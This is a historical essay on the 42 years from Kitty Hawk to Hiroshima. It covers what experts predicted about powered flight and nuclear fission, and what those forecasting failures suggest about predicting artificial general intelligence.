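# From the first flight to the atomic bomb: how fast the two technologies came, what people expected, and what this teaches about forecasting AI

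## The 42 years from Kitty Hawk to Hiroshima

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the interval between the first powered flight and the atomic bomb. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright made the first sustained, controlled flight in a powered machine heavier than air. Less than 42 years later, on 6 August 1945, an American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single atomic bomb. Many well-informed people had expected neither event so soon, or at all. Forecasters take this as a warning about AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. How well the example supports that warning depends on what happened in between, which was less of a single line of development than the two dates suggest.

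### The chronology

The Wrights' Flyer weighed 605 pounds. According to the National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight*, Wilbur Wright won a coin toss and made the first attempt on 14 December, but he climbed too steeply, stalled and dropped into the sand. Three days later, after repairs, Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The brothers took turns making three more flights, of 175 feet, 200 feet and 852 feet, the last in 59 seconds, according to a National Park Service panel. Then a gust rolled the Flyer over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

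The B-29 that bombed Hiroshima took off from the Pacific island of Tinian, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* places over 1,500 miles from Japan. That is more than 9,000 times the length of Wilbur's best flight. The bomb weighed 9,700 pounds, sixteen times as much as the Flyer, and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, according to the Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima*. About 70,000 people probably died from the initial effects, and probably over 100,000 had died by the end of 1945. After the attack, American aircraft dropped leaflets over Japan that equated one such bomb with the load of 2,000 B-29s.

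The first flight at Kitty Hawk took place on 17 December 1903, and the atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The interval is 41 years and 232 days, or about 41.6 years.

For the first 35 of those years nobody knew that fission existed. Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and neutrons (uncharged particles from inside the nucleus). In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found what looked like radium among the products. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) recounts that they could not separate it from barium, an element whose atoms are some 40% lighter than uranium's, and concluded that it was barium. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, her nephew, worked out that the nucleus had broken in two. Physicists had thought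 this impossible, according to the American Physical Society's *December 1938*, and the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls fission "totally unanticipated".

The Nation's *December 17, 1938* dates the discovery of fission to that day, exactly 35 years after the first flight. Other possible dates are 19 December, when Hahn wrote to Meitner about the barium, and 22 December, when he submitted the paper. The first use of fission in war came 6.6 years after any of these dates.

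| Date | Event | Years since the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | The Wrights fly at Kitty Hawk | 0 |
| 1908–1909 | Orville Wright flies trials for the US Army | about 5 |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium in irradiated uranium | 35.0 |
| March 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York measure the neutrons that fission releases | 35.2 |
| February 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate a critical mass for a bomb | 36.2 |
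| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first chain reaction | 39.0 |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test | 41.6 |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | 41.6 |

So the 42 years cover two developments that ran mostly in parallel. Aviation supplied the means of delivering the bomb but contributed nothing to its physics. Nuclear research was also under way during the 35 years before fission was discovered. Physicists had known for decades that the nucleus held enormous energy, and they studied it intensively through the 1930s, but they lacked any clear way to release that energy. Forty-two years is therefore the wrong figure for how long either technology took to go from a crude prototype to a weapon that changed the world.

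### What an aeroplane needs

Two years before the first flight, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that the difficulties fell into three classes: wings that hold the machine up, power to drive it through the air, and balance and steering once it is flying (Wright, 1901, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*).

A wing produces lift by pushing air downward as it moves. The standard equation is

L = C × ½ρV² × A

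where L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the speed of the wing relative to the air, A the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the flow. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a wind of 30 miles per hour has (30/21)², or slightly more than twice, the lifting power of a wind of 21, a comparison that Wright gave his audience. The speed that counts is speed through the air. At Kitty Hawk the Flyer crept over the sand at 6.8 miles per hour into a 27-mile wind, and its wings felt 34.

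An aircraft's engine must be powerful enough to overcome drag, the resistance of the air, and light enough for the wings to carry. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wright's talk, said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 builders had got steam engines down to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12½ and 15.

Control was the hard part. Lift acts as if through a single point, the centre of pressure, and an aircraft balances when this point coincides with its centre of gravity. But every gust moves the centre of pressure. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal skilfully shifted his body to keep the two points aligned. He made some two thousand glides, but Wilbur Wright reckoned that they totalled only about five hours in the air over five years, and Lilienthal died after a fall in 1896. The Wrights instead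 moved surfaces of the machine. A small front wing controlled pitch (nose up or down), and twisting the main wings controlled roll (one side up or down). The addition of a movable tail to control yaw (nose left or right) made their 1902 glider the first aircraft with active control of all three motions, according to NASA.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright considered wings and power "already to a certain extent solved" and thought only balance was still missing. He was right that balance was the decisive obstacle, but he underrated the problems with wings and power. His 1900 glider had needed an angle of nearly 20° to carry a man in a wind where Lilienthal's tables implied about 3° or less. In 1903 the brothers could not buy a light enough engine or an efficient propeller, so they designed both, using their own wind-tunnel data for the propeller.

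### What a fission bomb needs

A fission bomb runs on a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one fission cause at least one more. According to the Department of Energy's *Early Bomb Design*, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, assumed that each fission of uranium-235 released 2.2 neutrons on average. Some of these neutrons escape from the material, and atoms absorb others without splitting. If an average of k neutrons from each fission cause another fission, one fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1.

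A fission chain reaction grows very fast. In the idealised case of k = 2, where each fission causes two more, there have been about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions after 80 generations, nearly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235. Half of the energy comes from the last generation, and a reaction that stops five generations early yields only about 3% of the full amount.

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, meaning atoms that neutrons split readily. Natural uranium is unsuitable because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which tends to slow neutrons down and then absorb them. The useful isotope (a variety of the same element with a different mass) is uranium-235. It is chemically identical to uranium-238 and barely lighter, so separating the two requires industrial-scale plants. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb. A slow chain reaction in ordinary uranium turns some of the uranium-238 into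 plutonium, which chemists can extract.

The bomb also needs enough of the material in one place. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, while fissions occur throughout its volume. As a lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. It depends on the material, its purity, shape and density, and what surrounds it.

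Finally, a bomb has to be assembled fast. Its material must stay below the critical mass until the moment of use and then come together before a stray neutron can start the reaction early. If the reaction does start early, the first energy released blows the material apart and stops the reaction, and most of the yield is lost. For uranium, the designers used a gun that fired one piece into another, the method used in the Hiroshima bomb, and they wanted it to reach 3,000 feet per second. For plutonium, where stray neutrons were a worse problem, they turned to implosion, in which shock waves from all sides squeeze a sphere until it becomes critical.

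In 1901 Wilbur Wright could list what flight still required, but nobody could have made such a list for the atomic bomb before 1939. Once fission was known, physicists could quickly outline what a bomb would require, and the long work that remained was mostly measurement and industrial work.

### Terms for talking about forecasts

A milestone is a dated event that shows a capability exists, and the date depends on how the capability is defined. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Wright way to fly* points out that balloons carried people in 1783, and Wright told his Chicago audience of an earlier 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground but nobody could balance or steer. Kitty Hawk is the milestone only for powered, sustained and controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine.

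The demonstration-to-use lag is the time between a technology's first working demonstration and its first use with large practical consequences. For the bomb, it was three weeks if the Trinity test counts as the demonstration, and 2.7 years if Fermi's chain reaction does. For the aeroplane, it was more than ten years if the First World War counts as the first such use. About five years after Kitty Hawk, the Army was still holding trials. The Federal Aviation Administration's edition of Orville Wright's *How We Made the First Flight* includes the memories of a man born in August 1899 who, at age nine, watched Orville fly one of these trials at Fort Myer, Virginia.

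Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If it grows from N₁ to N₂ in t years, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

In Chanute's figures, engine weight fell from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 over fifteen years, a sixfold rise in power per pound. The doubling time is T = 15 × 0.693/1.792, or 5.8 years, equivalent to growth of about 13% a year. The formula assumes a steady rate, which can't be checked with only two points.

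Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated person who is 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one to estimate its probability. Here the estimate depends heavily on which class the forecaster chooses. Flight in 1901 belongs with machines that people had long sought and whose obstacles they could name, while the bomb in 1903 belongs with applications of phenomena that nobody had yet discovered. It is far from obvious whether AGI is more like flight or the bomb.

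### Three questions in one citation

AI forecasters cite the interval because it makes fast change vivid and because it discredits experts' sense of how far off a technology is. The boy at Fort Myer was four when the Wrights first flew and 45 when the bomb fell. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) uses a similar span, the 66 years from the first flight to the Moon landing, to argue that AI could transform the world within the lives of people now living. The sharper argument is that Wilbur Wright and Fermi both made gloomy forecasts about things they went on to build within a few years, so an AI researcher's sense that AGI is decades off deserves little trust.

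That argument fails to separate three questions: whether a technology is possible, when it will first work, and when it will matter. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Birds had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible. Comparable evidence for a nuclear chain reaction came in March 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris and two groups at Columbia University in New York found that fission released enough neutrons. Some doubt remained, and as late as September 1941 Fermi got disappointing results from a large trial assembly of uranium and graphite.

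When a technology will first work depends on what the leading team knows, but outsiders may be watching another team. The press followed Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian, whose flying machine had War Department funding, while the Wrights worked in relative obscurity. A newspaper reader who judged the prospects of flight by Langley's failures in 1903 would have been misled, even though those failures were the best public evidence.

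How soon a technology matters depends on money, politics and demand as much as on engineering. According to HistoryNet's *The First Powered Flight by the Wright Brothers*, the flights of December 1903 received little press attention, partly because the brothers feared that rivals would steal their ideas. Their public demonstrations began only in 1908. Fear of a German bomb brought the government into fission research, and the American Institute of Physics attributes the scale of the whole programme to that fear. Fermi and Szilard had $6,000 for their graphite experiments in March 1940, and in December 1941 a government committee recommended $400,000 for a single method of separating uranium. Without the war, fission might have gone unused for much longer. AGI forecasters therefore need to specify whether they are dating the first system that qualifies or the first large effects on work or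 war. The gap between the two was three weeks for the atomic bomb and more than a decade for the aeroplane.

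## What experts said about powered flight before 1903

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer with a large popular readership, made the best-known scientific case against the aeroplane. He made it in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and again in the Independent, a New York weekly, on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. George Melville, chief engineer of the US Navy, also doubted the aeroplane, and called confident prophecies of success "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". But Newcomb gave detailed reasons, including a correct law of geometry, so we can see exactly where he went wrong.

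### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb's 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?* began with the history of invention. He argued that the wisest man of a century earlier, if asked to imagine the coming age, would have named the flying machine and missed the steamship, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. Inventors, in his view, had seldom solved the problems that people had longed to solve for centuries. Mathematicians, for example, had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, and had finally proved it impossible. Newcomb's reference class for flight was wonders "long sought and never found", so the nineteenth century's success with other inventions gave him no reason to expect flight.

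He then argued from mechanics that a flying vehicle must either float, like a balloon, or ride on moving wings. He ruled out balloons for ordinary traffic because one would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load. For wings, he compared two machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. Weight grows with volume, as the cube of the scale, while wing area grows only as the square. The larger machine therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the load. The larger engine doesn't make up the difference, because by his reckoning it gives more than four times the power but less than eight. Making the parts thinner would save weight but also make them weaker.

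Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first. He expected a watchmaker to build it and thought it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same pattern in animals, since most fliers are insects and the largest, the condor, is said to struggle into the air after a large meal. He thought that carrying even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". The metal would have to be so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton.

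Newcomb added objections in his 1903 article, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906). He argued that birds did not prove that people could fly, since no bird has to carry a 150-pound passenger. Only speed holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slowed down to land would drop. A steamship with a broken engine floats until the crew repairs it, but any breakdown in the air would be fatal. He now claimed to have proved, as completely as anything in physics has been proved, that known materials, machinery and forces could not make a practicable machine for flying long distances.

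Newcomb's claim depended on the word "known". He allowed that the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He thought this would require either a way of reversing gravity or a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, together with some unsuspected force to exploit it. He took such discoveries seriously because of a newly extracted substance, evidently radium, "a few specks of which contain power enough to start a railway train". He was more willing to expect surprises from what became nuclear physics than from familiar materials such as steel, cloth and wire.

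### The same law in the lift equation

The lift equation, L = C × ½ρV² × A, shows how much more power a larger machine needs under Newcomb's law. If every dimension of a machine doubles while its shape and the angle of its wings stay the same, C does not change. The weight increases eightfold and the area A fourfold, so V² has to double, which means the speed rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. Drag remains the same fraction of lift. Since power is drag multiplied by speed, each pound of weight needs 41% more power, and the whole machine needs 8 × √2, or 11.3, times as much.

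That is a real disadvantage, but the calculation doesn't show that flight is impossible. For any given engine technology, there is a size beyond which engines can't supply enough power. Newcomb needed figures for actual wings and engines to tell whether a man-carrying machine exceeded that size, and he gave almost none.

Captain Ferber, a French officer who was building his own machine, got the 1903 Flyer's figures from Octave Chanute in January 1904. A note to the letter *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* gives them as 338.6 kilograms, 47.3 square metres of wing and 12 horsepower. The weight must include the pilot, because the machine alone weighed 605 pounds (274 kilograms). At the Flyer's airspeed of 34 miles per hour (15.2 metres per second), with air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, ½ρV²A is about 6,560 newtons. The loaded machine weighed about 3,320 newtons, so the lift coefficient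 C had to be roughly 0.5, which a gently curved wing gives at an angle of a few degrees.

Power was tighter. At that speed 12 horsepower can overcome a drag of at most 18% of the machine's weight, and the chains and propellers wasted part of it. The Flyer flew without much to spare. Doubling it would have had these effects:

| | Flyer of 1903 | Same design at double scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with pilot and load | 747 lb | 5,976 lb |
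| Wing area | 509 sq ft | 2,036 sq ft |
| Weight per square foot of wing | 1.47 lb | 2.94 lb |
| Airspeed | 34 mph | 48 mph |
| Power | 12 hp | 136 hp |
| Weight per horsepower | 62 lb | 44 lb |
| Engine's share of the weight, at 15 lb per hp | 24% | 34% |

The last row uses the heavier of Chanute's 1901 figures for gas engines. He put the steam engines of about 1886 at 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, leaving only 27 of the Flyer's 747 pounds for the wings, the propellers and the pilot. A sceptic in 1886 was right that nobody could then build a machine of this kind that would fly. By 1901 engine builders had made engines light enough through ordinary improvements.

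The lift equation leaves out strength, and Newcomb had a point there. At double scale a strut carries eight times the load on four times the cross-section, so the stress in it doubles. But designers can change the design. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell made this objection to him, suggesting that builders could in effect combine many small machines. Newcomb granted that his law compares only machines of the same model, then asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand clockwork fliers. A modest answer already existed in the biplane, which stacks two wings and braces them into a stiff frame. The Wrights stretched cloth over wood and wire and had no use for Newcomb's metal sheet, which would have had more than eight times the Flyer's wing area. (Aluminium came close to the weight he asked for, though a sheet that thin would have flopped.)

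His worry about landing also came from a poorly chosen number. He imagined a wing ten feet on each side, which would have to move at up to a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. The Flyer had five times that wing area and needed an airspeed of about 50 feet per second. Because it flew into the wind at Kitty Hawk, it moved over the ground at only ten feet per second. He also worried about engine failure, but Lilienthal had already glided without an engine.

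### LeConte's change of mind

In November 1888, when engines were still heavy, Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, published *The Problem of a Flying Machine* in the Popular Science Monthly. He argued that no flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, and that an animal is a more effective machine than any people could hope to build. He said a flying machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, and concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible.

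Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, measured the forces on flat plates mounted on a long whirling arm driven by a steam engine. In *Experiments in Aerodynamics* (1891), he reported that one horsepower could sustain about 200 pounds at some 45 miles per hour. LeConte withdrew his verdict in response to Langley's experiments in *New Lights on the Problem of Flying*, published in the same magazine in 1894.

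Langley's figure was about three times too high, partly because he treated the friction of the air as negligible. The Flyer lifted only 62 pounds per horsepower, and at a lower speed. So LeConte moved in the right direction because of a wrong number. He still deserves credit for his reversal, because he had tied his argument to claims that an experiment could contradict, and he gave way when one did.

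Better evidence came in May 1896, when Langley launched a pilotless steam-driven model with wings nearly 14 feet across. It flew more than half a mile over the Potomac while Bell watched. Newcomb's prediction that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect was already out of date when he published it five years later.

### Langley's fall and the New York Times

The War Department then paid Langley to build a machine that could carry a man. On 7 October 1903, his assistant Charles Manly climbed aboard, a catapult launched the machine from the roof of a houseboat, and it fell into the Potomac. The New York Times called the trial a complete failure in its front-page headline the next day (*Flying Machine Fiasco*, 1903). On 9 October, the paper printed an editorial that is now the best-known piece written about the trial.

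*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* is mostly mockery. Its anonymous writer remarked that Manly was prudent to wear a cork jacket and Langley to stay in Washington. Its one serious argument is that mechanics never build a thing exactly as mathematicians calculate it, and a flying machine tolerates less error than other machines do. The famous estimate, that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years", comes from a comparison with evolution. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to fly well and a bird with none needs ten thousand, and that a machine would take longer because its matter is passive, while a bird wants to fly and keeps trying.

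Both machine figures are the bird figures multiplied by a thousand. The editorial gives no reason for the multiplier, and the bird figures were invented too. The sentence ends with a joking condition that someone must meanwhile overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials, which was Newcomb's point. Newstalk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) treats the passage as a "gross underestimation of human ingenuity", and many people have retold it the same way. The passage hardly counts as a forecast, because nobody at the paper had estimated anything.

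The pessimism behind the joke was sincere, though. The writer thought inventors could put their effort to better use. After Langley's machine failed again on 8 December, the Times wrote that it hoped he would stop wasting his time and money on airships. The Wrights flew nine days later. The paper can fairly be blamed for judging the whole problem by one team's launch.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

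The most quoted pessimistic forecast came from Wilbur Wright. At a dinner of the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying two years after that forecast. Wright said the experience had made him distrust his own predictions and avoid making any more.

No document from 1901 records the remark. The evidence for it is an after-dinner speech seven years later, in which Wilbur was joking at his own expense. The number also differs between accounts. In the brothers' authorised biography of 1943, Wilbur says on the way home from Kitty Hawk in 1901 that man won't fly for a thousand years. He is discouraged in both versions, and he had reason to be. The 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, and it sometimes turned the wrong way when its pilot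 twisted the wings.

Wright was more hopeful in public that September. In his Chicago lecture, a few weeks after the brothers came home, he predicted that once someone had solved balance and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He gave no date. That autumn he and Orville went back to work on the problem, which suggests they weren't sure it would outlast them. The recollection is decent evidence that a leading inventor despaired for a while after a bad season, but it doesn't show that he chose 1951 by weighing the evidence.

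### The optimists, and what the Wrights had measured

Other informed people expected success. In *The Problem of Manflight* (1894), the Boston pamphleteer James Means asked whether the nineteenth century or the twentieth would claim the flying machine. Chanute, a railway engineer who had collected the records of nearly every serious attempt, had already identified the right problem. In *Aeroplanes*, an August 1893 instalment of his survey, he judged that Lilienthal had attacked the most difficult and perhaps the most important problem, keeping balance in the air. Chanute also recognized the danger, noting that four earlier men who had managed to soar a little had each broken a leg.

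In 1895 H. G. Wells published a story, *The Argonauts of the Air*, in which a rich inventor builds a flying machine while the public laughs, and crashes it in London. In *Anticipations* (1901) he forecast that a successful aeroplane would fly and come home safely long before 2000, and very probably before 1950. The first flight came in December 1903, 46 years before 1950. But he had given 1950 as an outer limit, and a reader who took it as Wells's best guess would have been almost as surprised by the flight as a reader of Newcomb.

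The optimists also expected little from the machine once it worked. Chanute (1904) wrote in the March issue of Popular Science Monthly that flying machines would be fast and would serve for sport, but that nobody should think of them as commercial carriers. He thought the law of squares and cubes would keep aircraft small and limit the number of passengers. Newcomb concluded from the same law that there would be no aeroplanes. A Utah newspaper item, *Another Hope Fading*, quoted the Wrights' opinion that the machine would be useful chiefly in warfare and in reaching inaccessible places.

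The Wright brothers had met this scaling law as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and were surprised that the bigger ones flew worse. As adults they made the measurements that Newcomb's argument lacked. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, and measured the lift and drag of well over a hundred miniature wings. They found that a standard figure for air pressure, which they and others had used with Lilienthal's tables, was much too high, and that long, narrow wings lift more efficiently than short, broad ones. The next year they built a glider based on these measurements and flew it hundreds of times, confirming the figures at full size and learning to steer.

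After that, the Wrights could calculate how much engine power they needed. Orville Wright recalled in *How We Made the First Flight* that the brothers had planned an 8-horsepower machine weighing about 600 pounds with the pilot. When the finished engine produced 12 horsepower, they could add 150 pounds to strengthen the wings and other parts. The total of 750 pounds is almost exactly Ferber's figure. So the Wrights went to Kitty Hawk in 1903 knowing roughly how much power their wings required and that their engine could supply it.

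Their critics had no access to most of this. Wilbur's Chicago lecture was in print, but the brothers had shared their wind-tunnel tables only with a few correspondents such as Chanute. An outsider could have known by 1901 that engines were improving quickly, that men had glided and that a 14-foot model had flown. That was enough to reject Newcomb's "demonstration" but not to predict success within two years.

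### Disbelief after the fact

Hardly anyone believed the first flights had happened, so doubts about powered flight continued. Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, reconstructed the next five years from interviews with Orville Wright and with the newspapermen who had missed the story. In the spring of 1904 the brothers moved their trials to a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio, and invited the press, and a dozen or more reporters came. The wind was too light and the engine ran badly, and the machine hopped about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, but the engine failed again, and none of them came back after that.

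The Wrights flew their first full circle in that field in September 1904. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. A road, a railway and an electric tram line ran alongside the field. Dan Kumler, then city editor of the Dayton Daily News, told Kelly that passengers used to come to his office to ask why the paper printed nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," he said. The first magazine editor to report them was A. I. Root, a dealer in beekeepers' supplies, who saw the first circle and described it in Gleanings in Bee Culture. He offered his account to Scientific American, which did not use it.

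Officials were also slow to recognize powered flight. When the Wrights offered their invention to the War Department in 1905, an ordnance officer replied that the board would take no further action until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. The Wrights already had such a machine, but the department had received many proposals for flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and it answered theirs with the usual phrases.

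Much of the disbelief arose because people mistook one another's silence for independent evidence against the flights. Scientific American explained in 1906 that many people had found the claims incredible because they thought nobody could fly near a large city for almost six months without the fact becoming generally known. That reasoning is usually sound, since extraordinary events tend to make news, but it failed here because the editors who would have reported the flights were reasoning the same way. According to Kelly, passengers on passing trains assumed that if they were seeing a flying machine, the papers would have mentioned it.

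How far the Wrights themselves were to blame for the scepticism is disputed. Kelly, their authorised biographer, called their secrecy a legend that journalists adopted to cover their own embarrassment. The field was certainly open to anyone who took the tram. But Scientific American reported that the brothers, who had no patent yet and hoped to sell to the French government, had refused to make a statement or release photographs or data. They sent the Aero Club in New York a list of seventeen witnesses only later. Kelly also records that they did not fly in 1906 or 1907. So for more than two and a half years after October 1905, a sceptic could not have seen a flight and had to rely on the word of the inventors and their neighbours.

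In December 1905, a member of the French Aero Club cabled his brother-in-law Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, to have the Wrights' claims investigated. Weaver went to Dayton, met Orville, questioned families who had watched the flights, and was convinced within a day. His report set off a violent argument at the club in Paris, where most members still refused to believe it. Newcomb did not change his mind either. In 1906, eight months after the 24-mile flight, he reprinted his argument that powered flight was impossible in a book of essays, which he said in the preface he had brought up to date.

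Opinion changed only when people could watch the flights. In May 1908 the brothers returned to Kitty Hawk to practise. Correspondents hid in the woods for four days and saw them fly, twice with a passenger. Kelly found that even then one magazine returned an eyewitness article because it did not seem to qualify "either as fact or fiction". Wilbur flew before crowds near Le Mans in August, and Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer in September. Fewer than a thousand people came to the first trial, and they gasped when the machine left the ground.

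## Estimates of the chain reaction and the bomb, 1933 to 1945

Simon Newcomb ruled out the aeroplane but expected great things of radium. Thirty years later, in 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, told the public that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin discovered fission five years after that, and Rutherford's remark became a standard example of an expert failing to foresee a technology that was close. In less famous forecasts from 1941, committees advising on whether to build a bomb estimated the dates fairly accurately but were badly wrong about the cost.

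### Rutherford's "moonshine"

From about 1903 until the discovery of fission, physicists argued over whether anyone could release the atom's energy at will. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their opinions. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come later than travel to the Moon. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei in two by firing protons (hydrogen nuclei) at them from an accelerator. Hopes rose, and one newspaper promised an end to irksome manual labour.

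Rutherford answered this kind of talk on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) quotes the next day's Times, in which Rutherford calls the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and adds that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he makes a narrower claim, only about what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

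He was right within that limit. In a lecture of January 1936 he explained that each split lithium nucleus released some 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy a proton gains from one volt), but that only one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried 20,000 electronvolts, the lower of the two energies he discussed, the beam would use 2 × 10¹² electronvolts for each nucleus it split, more than 100,000 times the energy released. A post on the physics blog Backreaction, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN accelerators.

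Rutherford also knew that neutrons might change this calculation. His colleague James Chadwick had discovered them in 1932, and nuclei do not repel them. Rutherford told the same audience in 1936 that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity with little energy. Fission later provided a way to do this.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw all this earlier than he admitted, and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports him. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him. Around 1930 he took Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, aside and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter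 to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues could not tell whether this was intuition or idle chatter. Against Jenkin's view, Rutherford told an old friend in a private letter that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet", though he seems to have written the letter well before 1933.

Jenkin's idea is hard to test, since Rutherford would have said the same things in public whether he was hiding his fears or had honest doubts. But honest doubt is the simpler explanation, because other physicists with nothing to hide shared it. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University in New York agreed with Rutherford in the newspapers. Albert Einstein compared the effort to shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds. In 1936 Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal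 seemed. The dissenters included Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". His argument for optimism was weaker than the doubters' arguments because he was wrong about accelerators.

### Szilard's chain reaction

The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin earlier in 1933, after Hitler came to power, and settled in London. He later recalled realizing, while waiting to cross a London street, that there might be an element that releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. A large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He had recently read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs and dated the discovery that made them possible to 1933.

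The usual story dates Szilard's idea to the morning after Rutherford's speech, and Cartwright also places it on the next day. In Badash and colleagues' account, Szilard first went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction using alpha particles (helium nuclei) and protons, which would have failed for the reason Rutherford had given in Leicester. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," he told his friend Edward Teller. They suggest that he turned to neutrons only after this meeting. The traffic light story rests on Szilard's own memory, so the day is uncertain.

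In *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to two writers who cite these cases in discussing AI, Michael Aird points out that Rutherford's pessimism provoked Szilard into looking for a way round it. The forecast helped bring about its own failure, which makes the timing of the two events less surprising than it looks.

Szilard also had much less than the story implies, because he knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for British patents on a neutron chain reaction, and he assigned the idea to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He wrongly thought beryllium would work, and later had hopes for indium. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau had reached the same principle by 1934, remarking that a reaction in which neutrons released further neutrons would make it possible to release nuclear energy. In the same year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print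 that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces under Enrico Fermi's neutron bombardment in Rome, but nobody connected her suggestion with the idea of a chain reaction.

Szilard was the one man who had spent five years expecting a chain reaction. In the last days of December 1938, he gave up on indium, his best candidate, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. About a week earlier, Otto Hahn had submitted his paper on barium from uranium, the discovery that made a chain reaction possible. In late January 1939, the day after a Columbia team detected the energy from fission in its own experiment, Szilard cabled London to disregard the letter.

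### Fermi's ten percent

Around 1 February 1939 Szilard urged Fermi, who had fled Italy for Columbia, to keep results on neutrons secret from Germany. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and when asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Rabi, who was present, replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird takes the exchange from a footnote by the philosopher Toby Ord, so the evidence for the figure is second-hand.

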